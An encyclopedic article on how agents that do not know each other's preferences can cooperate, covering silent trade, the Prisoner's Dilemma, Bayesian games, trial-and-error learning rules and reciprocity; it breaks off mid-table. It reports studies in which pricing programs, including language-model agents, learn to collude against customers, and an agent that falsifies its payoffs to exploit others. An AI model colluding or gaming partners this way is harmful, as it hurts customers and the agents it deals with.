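# Cooperation between agents that do not know each other's preferences

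## What it means not to know another agent's preferences

Cooperation between agents that do not know each other's preferences is a problem in game theory, economics, anthropology and computer science. An agent is anything that chooses among actions to pursue some aim, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Its preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes. In the simplest models of cooperation, two agents each know what the other stands to gain. Strangers often do not know this, yet they trade, share roads and keep out of each other's way.

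The Greek historian Herodotus gives one of the oldest descriptions of such dealings in the *Histories* (Godley's translation, 1920), based on what the Carthaginians told him. Carthaginian sailors land on the African coast beyond the Pillars of Heracles (the Strait of Gibraltar), lay out their cargo on the beach, return to their ships and light a smoking fire. The local people see the smoke, come to the shore, put gold beside the goods and withdraw. If the sailors think the gold is a fair price, they take it and leave. If not, they return to their ships and wait while the others add gold until the sailors are satisfied. In this kind of exchange, which anthropologists call silent trade, the two peoples never speak, and neither learns why the other wants what it wants or how badly. Each only has to judge whether it prefers the other's pile to its own.

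Silent trade is a useful illustration, but it is poor evidence because historians do not fully trust the story. Harrison (2022), in *History as Contagion?*, points out that Herodotus gives all of it as the Carthaginians' own account, including the claim that neither side was unjust, and that commentators have placed the beach anywhere from Morocco to Ghana. Woodburn (2016), in *Silent trade with outsiders*, found many descriptions of the practice from around the world but almost none by eyewitnesses. A missionary on Luzon heard from lowlanders that the Negritos of the forest bartered only in secret, and then saw Negritos walk into town with their goods. For West Africa, Moraes Farias (1974), in *Silent Trade*, judged the evidence weak and suspected that writers had copied one another while the real trade went through brokers. Woodburn is less ready to dismiss the reports about hunter-gatherers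 and the farmers near them, because copying from Herodotus would be unlikely to produce so specific a pattern and isolated groups had good reason to fear outsiders' diseases. Harrison thinks the stories are exaggerated but have some basis.

Silent trade also depends on more shared knowledge than it appears to. Harrison asks what would stop the Carthaginians from waiting until an absurd quantity of gold lay on the sand, or the locals from picking up their gold and going home. Moraes Farias observes that the accounts presuppose "a shared table of market and moral values". Both sides must recognise an offer and leave the other's unguarded pile alone.

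### Two games

Game theorists describe such situations by listing what each player can do and what each gets from every combination of choices. A player's payoffs are numbers that express how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

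| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Both players would be better off if they cooperated and got 3 each. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Every outcome in the table except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal.

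This result does not require selfish players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point for players with any goals, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two charitable funds have 10,000 dollars each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both pay for climate work, each counts 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, so both clean streets.

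In the second game, Anna and Bo want to meet but cannot contact each other beforehand. Anna would rather meet at the market and Bo at the harbour.

| | Bo goes to the market | Bo goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes to the market** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna goes to the harbour** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both meetings are equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal, so neither concept helps Anna and Bo choose between them. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own preferred place two times in three. They then meet only four times in nine and expect 2/3 each, which is less than either would get by giving way. When several outcomes would benefit both parties but they disagree about which is best, they face a bargaining problem (see "Disagreement about what counts as fair").

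In both games the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so theorists call them mixed-motive games. Cooperation here means joint behaviour that leaves every participant better off than if each had acted alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in nearly the same way, as agents seeking to improve their joint welfare. Cooperation in this sense may harm outsiders. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention firms whose pricing algorithms learn to collude, which harms their customers.

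### Four degrees of ignorance

Anna might know that Bo prefers the harbour but not how much he prefers it. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of players who compete for money. Each player knows that the others want more of it, but not how much risk they would take to get it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, not knowing how strong the other player's preferences are makes no difference, because defecting is the best choice as long as the four payoffs keep their order. In the meeting game, it matters if Anna and Bo want whoever cares less to give way.

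She might not know what he wants at all. He may prefer the market too, or he may hope to avoid her. If he hopes to avoid her, they have nothing to cooperate about, and any signal of where she is going will help him stay away.

An agent can also not know its own payoffs in advance. A traveller who has seen neither meeting place finds out what meeting at one of them is worth by going there. Harsanyi allows for this, and his formal model replaces whatever no player knows about the payoffs with its expected value.

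Finally, an agent may not know that another agent is there. A shopkeeper whose takings fall may blame the weather when the cause is a new rival two streets away. The fourteenth-century traveller Ibn Battuta, whom Harrison cites, heard of fur merchants in a less extreme position. They never saw their partners in silent trade and could not tell whether these were men or genii, but they knew that someone was trading with them. Harsanyi's model does not cover the shopkeeper's case, because its players all know who is playing and what each of them could do. Agents in the shopkeeper's position can still adjust to results, and "Learning to cooperate by trial and error" examines how much cooperation that can produce.

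### Types and the shared prior

Harsanyi was trying to avoid an infinite regress. What Anna does depends on what she thinks Bo wants, but also on what she thinks Bo thinks she wants, on what she thinks he thinks she thinks he wants, and so on. With *n* players, each must form *n* − 1 guesses about the others' payoffs and (*n* − 1)² guesses about the others' guesses.

His solution was to add an imaginary lottery before the game. The lottery gives each player a type, meaning everything private about that player: its payoffs and its beliefs about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. Formally, the lottery is a joint probability distribution *R*\*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) over the types of all *n* players, and player *i* derives its beliefs about the others by conditioning *R*\* on its own type, *c*ᵢ. The players now all know the rules and are missing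 only each other's types, much as card players can't see each other's hands, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply again.

The meeting game shows how this stops the regress. Suppose that either player may prefer either place, that meeting at one's favourite is worth 2, at the other place 1, and missing each other 0. The lottery has these odds:

| | Bo prefers the market | Bo prefers the harbour |
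|---|---|---|
| **Anna prefers the market** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Anna prefers the harbour** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Anna prefers the market, she puts the probability that Bo does too at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. She also knows that Bo puts the probability that she prefers the market at 0.8 if he prefers it himself, and at 0.2 if he prefers the harbour. All higher-order beliefs follow from the same four probabilities. If Bo goes to whichever place he prefers, she expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from going to the market and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from going to the harbour. No type of either player gains by departing from the plan of going to their preferred place, so the plan is an equilibrium, although they fail to meet one time in five.

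All of this depends on the shared odds, which economists call a common prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi argued that one should use a model with a common prior unless there are special reasons against it. He also showed that the theory extends to players whose beliefs fit no single distribution. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily accept that each person has their own preferences but have been so unwilling to accept that each has their own probabilities. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, objected that the theory of mechanism design, which deals with rules such as those of auctions, assumes too much common knowledge, and they rebuilt part of it with richer sets of types.

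The objection is especially serious for strangers. Traders in one market town have met the same range of customers and may well hold similar views about what a newcomer is likely to want. Two peoples whose only contact is through goods left on a beach have no such shared experience. Harsanyi's device replaces unknown preferences with known probabilities, so it assumes that each side already knows a good deal about the other.

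### Unknown, different, unpredictable

Not knowing another agent's preferences is a different problem from having different preferences. Each of the two charitable funds knows exactly what the other values, but they value different things. When two people both prefer the market and neither knows that the other does, one of them can solve the problem by honestly saying so. Telling Bo the truth about what Anna wants helps much less when he wants something else.

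Knowing another agent's preferences is also different from knowing its strategy. Anna may know Bo's payoffs exactly and still not know where he will go, because the meeting game has more than one equilibrium. Even identical preferences do not determine what the players will do. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) gives a game in which both players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Sensible learners can still settle on B and stay there. It is also possible to predict behaviour without knowing preferences. A driver can rely on oncoming traffic to keep to its side of the road without knowing where anyone is going or why. Much of what people call understanding a stranger is prediction of this kind, and it may need no knowledge of preferences.

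Agents can differ in their ultimate values as well as in where they prefer to meet. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many genuine ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, that they conflict, and that no common measure ranks them, so even a wise choice between them can involve real loss. This is value pluralism in the strong sense, a claim about values themselves. Here the term means only that agents with different ultimate values continue to exist and have no agreed way to rank those values. Someone who thinks Berlin was wrong and that one correct ranking exists can still accept this weaker claim, as long as others keep disagreeing about the ranking.

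An agent may still wish others well under such pluralism. Friendliness here means a disposition to help others, or at least not to harm them, that does not depend on sharing their aims. It can hold between any two agents. The older term "Friendly AI", which goes back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, refers more narrowly to an artificial intelligence whose makers have designed its goals to be good for humanity.

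### Agents from different developers

Computer programs that act for people now interact with unfamiliar programs that do the same. Loftin and colleagues observe that agents from different companies will not have access to each other's source code, and that people may be unable to describe their own preferences fully in advance. They therefore study games with private payoffs, in which each agent knows its own payoffs but not its partner's. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep an agent's objective private, since a firm whose purchasing agent announced the highest price it would pay could expect to pay that price.

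Cooperation can fail even when each developer has good intentions and the agents know each other's payoffs perfectly. In another of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two agents provide a service together and each picks a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is that quality, which is also what its users care about, plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower number, or 2 each in a tie. If both pick 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and undercutting pays in the same way at every level until both choose 0 and get 2. Dafoe and colleagues count understanding other agents as only one of the capacities that cooperation requires, alongside communication, commitment and institutions.

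Some developers may choose to make their agents' source code open. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine that donors insist on open-source software for their two funds, so that each program can read the other before it decides. In the simplest scheme, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This fails for the funds, whose programs may differ because each contains code for its own causes.

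## Learning to cooperate by trial and error

An agent that knows nothing about the others can still notice how well it is doing and change its behaviour accordingly. In the 1950s the psychologist Sidowski and his colleagues began to study whether this is enough for cooperation, using an experiment they named the minimal social situation. Two players repeatedly choose between two buttons. One button rewards the other player and one harms them, and neither affects the person who presses it. In the strict version, neither player knows that the other exists.

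*Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives an everyday example. Every morning Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. Neither parent knows that the children share their snacks at school. Peanuts make Alf's son ill, and cheese makes Beth's daughter ill. Each parent's choice therefore affects only the other parent's child.

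| | Beth packs popcorn (C) | Beth packs peanuts (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf packs raisins (C)** | +, + | −, + |
| **Alf packs cheese (D)** | +, − | −, − |

The first sign in each cell is Alf's result. Counting the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5 and 3 as good and 1 and 0 as bad gives this table. The simplification removes the temptation to defect, because a player's choice no longer changes their own payoff. It also makes all four outcomes equilibria, so equilibrium reasoning would not help Alf and Beth even if they could see the table.

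### Win-stay, lose-shift

In 1959 the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley suggested that people in this situation follow a rule now called win-stay, lose-shift. A player begins with an arbitrary choice, repeats it after a good result and switches after a bad one. If both players follow the rule exactly, only four histories are possible.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
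| C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If Alf starts with raisins and Beth with peanuts, Alf's son falls ill and Alf switches to cheese. Beth's child is well, so she packs peanuts again. On the second day both children fall ill, both parents switch, and from the third day on both children are well. The one-sided outcome cannot last, because the player who suffers changes behaviour, which harms the player who was doing well.

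Win-stay, lose-shift requires a player only to remember its own last choice and have a standard for telling good results from bad ones. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move (see "Reciprocity when the other side's wants are unknown"), requires a player to know that there is another player and to see what that player did. Win-stay, lose-shift also works in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as both players count payoffs of 3 and 5 as good. Against someone who always defects, however, it cooperates every second round. With the payoffs used earlier, it then averages 0.5 a round, while the defector averages 3.

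### Larger groups

In 1990, Coleman, Colman and Thomas extended the situation to any number of players in a circle, where each player's choice rewards or harms only the next player. They proved that whether exact win-stay, lose-shift leads to cooperation depends on group size.

To see why, let *x*ᵢ be player *i*'s choice, with 0 for C and 1 for D. The player keeps their choice if the previous player in the circle chose C and switches if that player chose D. The next choice is therefore *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₁, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. After two rounds it is *x*ᵢ + 2*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ₋₂, which equals *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₂ because the middle term is always 0. After four rounds it is *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₄. In a group of four, the player four places back is player *i* again, so the sum is 0 for everyone and all four players cooperate from then on. The same holds for groups of 8, 16 and every other power of two, whatever the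 players chose at the start.

In a group with an odd number of players, everyone ends up cooperating only if all of them happened to make the same first choice. If they choose at random, the probability of this is 1/4 for three players and 1/64 for seven. Groups of 6, 10 and other even numbers that are not powers of two fall in between. Six players reach joint cooperation from only 4 of their 64 possible starting points. From D, D, C, C, D, D, for example, they go through this cycle for ever:

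1. D, D, C, C, D, D
2. C, C, D, C, D, C
3. C, C, D, D, D, D
4. D, C, D, C, C, C
5. D, D, D, D, C, C
6. D, C, C, C, D, C
7. D, D, C, C, D, D again

Some errors would help such a group. Colman later proved that cooperation becomes certain in the long run, for any group size, if players always choose C when the rule prescribes C but only sometimes choose D when it prescribes D. If players also sometimes choose D when the rule prescribes C, their errors can undo cooperation as easily as they create it.

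### What people did in the laboratory

Sidowski's first players sat in separate rooms with electrodes on their hands. Each player had two buttons, one that gave the other player points and one that gave them an electric shock. Researchers soon dropped the shocks and used points alone. According to Colman and colleagues, players in these early experiments typically made about 75% cooperative choices after 200 rounds, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. A few pairs settled on cooperating every time. In interviews afterwards, the players showed no sign of having realized that another person was involved.

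Cooperation in these pairs grew far more slowly than the rule predicts, and it barely grew in larger groups. In 1962, Kelley and colleagues tested 28 groups of three and 14 groups of four. About 50% of choices were cooperative in both group sizes, with no improvement over 150 rounds. In 1970, Smith and Murdoch found a small increase, but only in groups of four.

In the early experiments, an experimenter often delivered the results by hand once both players had chosen, so the timing could have hinted that someone else was involved. The points were also worth nothing. Colman and colleagues instead used networked computers with random delays and paid 5 pence for every good result. Their 85 students played 200 rounds in ten pairs, five groups of three, five of four and five of six. None of them guessed that the decisions of others affected their pay. Cooperation rose over time only in pairs.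 The rise was modest. It was significant in an analysis of the full series of rounds but fell just short of significance in a comparison of four blocks of 50 rounds. With only ten pairs, this is weak confirmation of the older results.

The players followed the rule better after good results than after bad ones. After a good result they repeated their choice more than twice as often as they changed it, but after a bad result they were almost as likely to repeat it as to change it. Such errors do more damage in a larger circle. In a pair, a cooperative choice can bring back a reward through one other person, but in a group of four, three other people in a row must respond correctly. This would explain why groups of four did not learn at all, although the theorem predicts that they will cooperate within a few rounds.

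More information about the situation did not help much. Sidowski told some players that they and someone in another room controlled each other's points and shocks, but these players cooperated no more than the others. Colman and colleagues told some pairs that their computers were linked. These pairs did slightly worse than pairs who did not know, perhaps because they had more wrong theories to test. Groups of more than two rarely learned to cooperate even when they could stop and talk, because they still did not know how the payoffs worked.

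### A rule that finds the highest total

Win-stay, lose-shift works when there are only two actions and every result is clearly good or bad. Engineers need a more general rule for problems such as running a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, so the farm may produce more if the front turbines take less energy from the wind. Nobody has an accurate model of how the turbines affect one another, and the turbines may be unable to communicate. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents a learning rule for such cases that uses only an agent's own past actions and payoffs. Game theorists call such a rule completely uncoupled.

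Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff (the payoff it expects from that action) and a mood, either content or discontent. Payoffs, *u*, lie between 0 and 1. The rule also uses a small constant ε, between 0 and 1, and a constant *c* that is larger than the number of agents, *n*. In every round, each agent does the following.

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with the tiny probability ε*ᶜ* it tries another one. A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random.
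2. If a content agent repeated its benchmark action and got its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
3. In every other case, the agent takes the new action and payoff as its benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε¹⁻*ᵘ* and otherwise discontent.

If ε is 0.01, an agent that has just received a payoff of 0.9 becomes content with probability 0.63. The probability is 0.16 after a payoff of 0.6, 0.025 after 0.2 and 0.01 after 0. An agent therefore tends to keep searching until it receives a high payoff.

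Marden and colleagues proved that, as ε approaches 0, the agents spend almost all their time in states where everyone is content and the sum of their payoffs is as high as possible. The theorem holds for every interdependent game, meaning one in which, however the agents are divided into two groups, each group can change the payoff of someone in the other. The rule can fail when only one group can affect the other. In one of the paper's examples, the first player gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever the second player does. The first player therefore settles on A, even though the sum of the payoffs would be highest if both players chose B.

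A Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the rule works. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.9, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, and mutual defection gives each 0.2. Two discontent players settle on an outcome if both become content with it. Once they have played that outcome, the probability that both become content in the same round is the product of their individual probabilities, ε²⁻*ᵂ*, where *W* is their total payoff.

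| Outcome | Total payoff | Probability that both settle, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| One exploits the other | 0.9 | 0.0063 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.0006 |

Mutual cooperation is the easiest outcome to enter, and its advantage over the others grows as ε shrinks. To a first approximation, all four outcomes are equally easy to leave, because one experiment is enough to end any of them. Suppose both players are cooperating and player 1 tries defecting. Player 1 gets 0.9 and may well be content. Player 2's payoff falls to 0, so player 2 almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. As soon as player 2 defects, player 1's payoff drops to 0.2 and player 1 almost certainly becomes discontent too. Both then search until they settle again, most probably on mutual cooperation.

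The rule reaches mutual cooperation, even though this is not an equilibrium of the game, because agents do not look for the best reply to what the others are doing. A related rule in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) adds two intermediate moods, hopeful and watchful, so that an agent waits another round before reacting to a change it did not cause. A content agent also keeps a new action only if its payoff was higher than the old one's. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, this rule selects the one with the highest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

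### Adding up payoffs

The theorem of Marden and colleagues is about the sum of payoffs, which makes sense only if the payoffs are on the same scale. If we divide all of player 2's payoffs in the last example by ten, the totals change, but in the usual theory of utility the numbers still describe the same preferences, because player 2 ranks the four outcomes in the same order and would accept the same gambles between them.

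| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Player 1 exploits player 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Player 2 exploits player 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The rule now selects the outcome in which player 1 exploits player 2. When ε is 0.01, the probability that player 2 becomes content is 0.010 when exploited, with a payoff of 0, and 0.013 under mutual cooperation. Player 2 is therefore almost as likely to settle for being exploited as for any other outcome, so player 1's payoff determines which outcome is selected.

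Pradelski and Young acknowledge that multiplying or shifting an agent's payoffs changes what the agents learn to do under their rule, and that the process "implicitly makes interpersonal comparisons of welfare". This is harmless in a wind farm, where every payoff is an amount of power and the engineers want the largest total. Strangers' payoffs have no such common unit, so whoever assigns numbers to them also decides how much each agent counts, even though the agents themselves need to know nothing about each other's preferences.

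Cooperation in the sense used here leaves every participant better off, and a high total does not guarantee that, even on an agreed scale. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 0.9 and mutual cooperation yielded only 0.4 each, exploitation would have the higher total and the rule would select it.

### When one player departs from the rule

The guarantee also assumes that all agents follow the rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examined what happens when one agent does not. If that agent chooses at random in every round, perhaps because of a fault, the others are nearly always discontent and never settle. If it always takes the same action, the others may settle on a poor outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, if one player always cooperates, their partner learns to defect, since only the partner's own payoff still varies.

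A selfish player can do better by departing from the rule. Suppose player 1 in the same game treats a payoff of 0.5 as if it were only 0.02 and a payoff of 0.8 as if it were 0.9. Mutual cooperation now counts for 0.52 in total and player 1's exploitation of player 2 for 0.9, so the rule leads to exploitation, and player 1 really receives 0.8 instead of 0.5. Player 2 sees only its own payoffs, so it cannot detect the change. Shah and Marden used this argument to prove that every completely uncoupled rule that leads its followers to the highest total in all interdependent games gives some player in some game a reason to switch to another rule. They suggest that agents may need to communicate or coordinate to protect themselves.

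This matters less when one owner controls all the agents, as in a wind farm, although a faulty turbine could still disrupt the others. It matters a great deal when the agents have different owners, because each owner would gain by building an agent that is hard to please.

### How long it takes

Marden and colleagues prove what happens in the limit but not how long it takes, and the rule appears to be very slow. With two agents, ε at 0.01 and *c* at 3, a content agent experiments once in a million rounds. If the two have settled on mutual defection, they will stay there for about 500,000 rounds on average before either experiments. A smaller ε makes the final result more reliable but the search even slower. When ε is 0.01, two discontent players who come upon mutual cooperation are about four times as likely to settle on it as two who come upon exploitation are to settle on that. When ε is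 0.0001, they are about sixteen times as likely, but each content agent experiments only once in a trillion rounds.

Larger groups fare much worse because *c* has to exceed the number of agents. With ε at 0.1 and *c* at 11, a group of ten agents would experiment on average once every ten billion rounds. If each agent has two actions, the group has 1,024 combinations to try once it starts searching. If the best combination gives each agent 0.6, the probability that all ten become content with it in the same round is one in ten thousand.

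Later work has made small improvements to such rules. In *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) still assume interdependence and start from a rule like that of Pradelski and Young, but their agents stop experimenting once they receive the highest possible payoff. If some combination of actions gives everyone that payoff, the agents are certain to reach one eventually and stay there. When payoffs vary by chance, the agents repeat an action for several rounds and average the results. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret have also applied a version of the method to sharing channels in wireless networks.

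### Limits on uncoupled learning

Two results from game theory suggest that better design can only partly overcome these difficulties. Both concern reaching equilibrium rather than the highest total payoff, and in both, agents can observe one another's behaviour. A rule is uncoupled (though not completely uncoupled) if an agent may respond to others' actions and its own payoffs, but not to others' payoffs.

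Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule that adjusts behaviour smoothly and without randomness can guarantee that play converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time.

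If one of player 3's payoffs is raised by about 4%, players 2 and 3 still choose each action half the time in equilibrium, but player 1 chooses the first one 51% of the time. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has to treat the games alike. When the others are at 50%, the rule must leave player 1 at 51% in the second game, so it also leaves player 1 at 51% in the first game instead of returning player 1 to the equilibrium of 50%. The same problem arises for the other two players, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that small disturbances then drive play away from the equilibrium.

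Hart and Mas-Colell list most of the ways around this result. Uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in some families of games, including those that players can solve by ruling out bad strategies one after another, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. Other rules stay near equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

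Random search takes time. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) measures how much information players must exchange in any such procedure when each starts out knowing only its own payoffs and can see everyone's actions. In the worst case, the number of bits needed to find an equilibrium without randomised strategies, or to establish that there is none, grows exponentially with the number of players. For 30 players with two actions each, it is at least 2³⁰, or about a billion. If each player reveals one bit per round by acting, this takes more than 35 million rounds. The proof connects the search for an equilibrium to a problem whose communication requirement was already known, finding out whether two long lists held by different people have an item in common.

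Hart and Mansour show that even if all the players know the probability distribution from which their payoffs come, as Harsanyi assumed, the average amount of communication needed is still exponential for some distributions. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extends the exponential bound to approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a little by changing strategy.

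Correlated equilibrium is much easier to reach. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals that may be linked, as when drivers obey a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring the signal. The communication needed to find one grows only polynomially with the number of players. The section "Conventions and norms as a substitute for knowledge" covers what learners can achieve with agreed signals.

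These results rule out a general method that would let a large number of agents quickly find an equilibrium in every game when they start out knowing nothing of each other's payoffs. They describe the worst case, though, and a group of neighbours usually plays an easier game.

### People who cannot see the payoffs

In the minimal social situation, self-interest does not conflict with cooperation, because neither player gains by harming the other. Public-goods games add that conflict. In a typical version, each of four players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A contribution of 1 returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6.

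The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West compared the usual game in 2013 with one in which players did not know that other people were involved. These players put money into a "black box" that returned money according to a formula they could not see, and they contributed about as much as players in the usual game. When the researchers made it clearer how contributions benefited others, players contributed less. Burton-Chellew and West concluded that experimenters had been too quick to attribute such contributions to concern for others.

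Similar averages do not prove similar motives, however. Someone who faces a black box may put in half the money as a reasonable guess, while someone who understands the game may do so out of fairness. Changes in contributions over time are better evidence. Contributions in repeated public-goods games usually fall, and in 2015 Burton-Chellew and West, with Heinrich Nax, argued that learning from one's own payoffs can explain this. A player who holds money back immediately earns more, so ordinary trial and error leads away from cooperation. The rule of Marden and colleagues avoids this only because its followers respond so strongly to any change that one person's gain soon disappears.

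Hidden payoffs can also make cooperation more likely. In 2017 the economists Steffen Huck, Johannes Leutgeb and Ryan Oprea reported an experiment in which people acted as competing firms over many rounds. Players who had information about how their own payoffs worked cooperated less in the long run than players who did not. Most theories of cooperation predict that such information will help or at least do no harm. Players began with simple rules of thumb and later replaced them, but those with more information were less likely to switch to rules that favour cooperation. A firm that can calculate its best reply to a rival's output has a reason to produce more, which lowers the profits of both.

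### Pricing algorithms

In a market, this kind of cooperation is collusion at the customers' expense. In a 2020 simulation, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that programs that set prices can learn to collude by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. The programs had access to recent prices but no information about how demand worked, and they could not send each other messages.

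The pricing programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting although nobody had designed them to do so. This learning usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which led some economists to doubt that real firms would see the same effect.

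Pricing agents built on large language models start with knowledge from their training and can reach high prices much faster than agents that learn from scratch. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that such agents quickly arrived at high prices without being told to collude, and that apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Sellers do not always need to punish each other to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, studies a seller that commits to a standard kind of learning algorithm, one that does about as well over time as the best single price would have done. If a second seller maximises its own revenue against that algorithm, prices can end up close to monopoly levels. Neither seller threatens the other, so a rule that forbade pricing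 programs to punish their rivals would not by itself protect customers.

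## Reciprocity when the other side's wants are unknown

Reciprocity can produce cooperation much faster than trial and error, because an agent responds directly to what its partner does. Its best-known form is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which won the tournament against 13 other entries.

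In the tournament, the moves were labelled as cooperation and defection, and every entrant knew what each was worth to both sides. Strangers have no such labels, so an agent following tit for tat has to judge whether its partner's last act was help or harm, and which of its own acts the partner will regard as help. The second judgement requires some idea of what the partner wants.

### A gift that looks like a refusal

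Suppose Anna and Bo can send each other a parcel every week, at a cost of 1 to the sender. Anna wants tea but not honey, and Bo wants honey but not tea. A parcel is worth 2 to someone who wants its contents and 0 to someone who does not.

| | Bo sends tea | Bo sends honey | Bo sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna sends honey** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Anna sends tea** | 1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
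| **Anna sends nothing** | 2, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each assumes that the other has the same taste, so Anna sends tea and Bo sends honey. Neither can use what arrives, and each loses 1 by sending a parcel. Anna judges Bo's parcel by its benefit to her, which is zero, so she counts it as a defection, and Bo does the same with hers. The following week neither sends anything, and under tit for tat neither ever sends a parcel again. If each had sent what the other wanted, both would have gained 1 a week.

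They can repair this by treating a bad reaction as evidence about the parcel as well as about the partner. If both switch to the other kind of parcel after the first week, both send the right kind in the second week and only have to keep sending it. Copying the parcel they last received is not enough. If Anna sends honey because she received honey, and Bo sends tea because he received tea, both get it right in the second week, but copying again makes both get it wrong in the third.

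The search takes longer when there are more kinds of parcel. If there are ten and Anna tries them in random order, she sends an average of 4.5 wrong ones before the right one, and needs about five good weeks to recover the expense. She can shorten the search by watching what Bo buys for himself. The honey he sent is also a clue if he assumes that others share his taste.

Reactions are less reliable when the partner gains by faking them. Bo has no reason to hide that he likes honey, but he has a reason to look disappointed with one jar if Anna would then send two. If he knows the price of tea, he could also judge Anna's intentions by what her parcel cost her. The tea was useless to him, but a partner who meant to exploit him would hardly have paid for it.

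### How likely a reciprocator has to be

Even when Anna and Bo read each other's moves correctly, Anna may not know whether Bo is willing to reciprocate. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, perhaps because each round has a 10% chance of being the last. A payoff of 1 in every round then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Anna compares tit for tat with constant defection, first against a partner who is willing to reciprocate and then against one who isn't.

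| Anna's strategy | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
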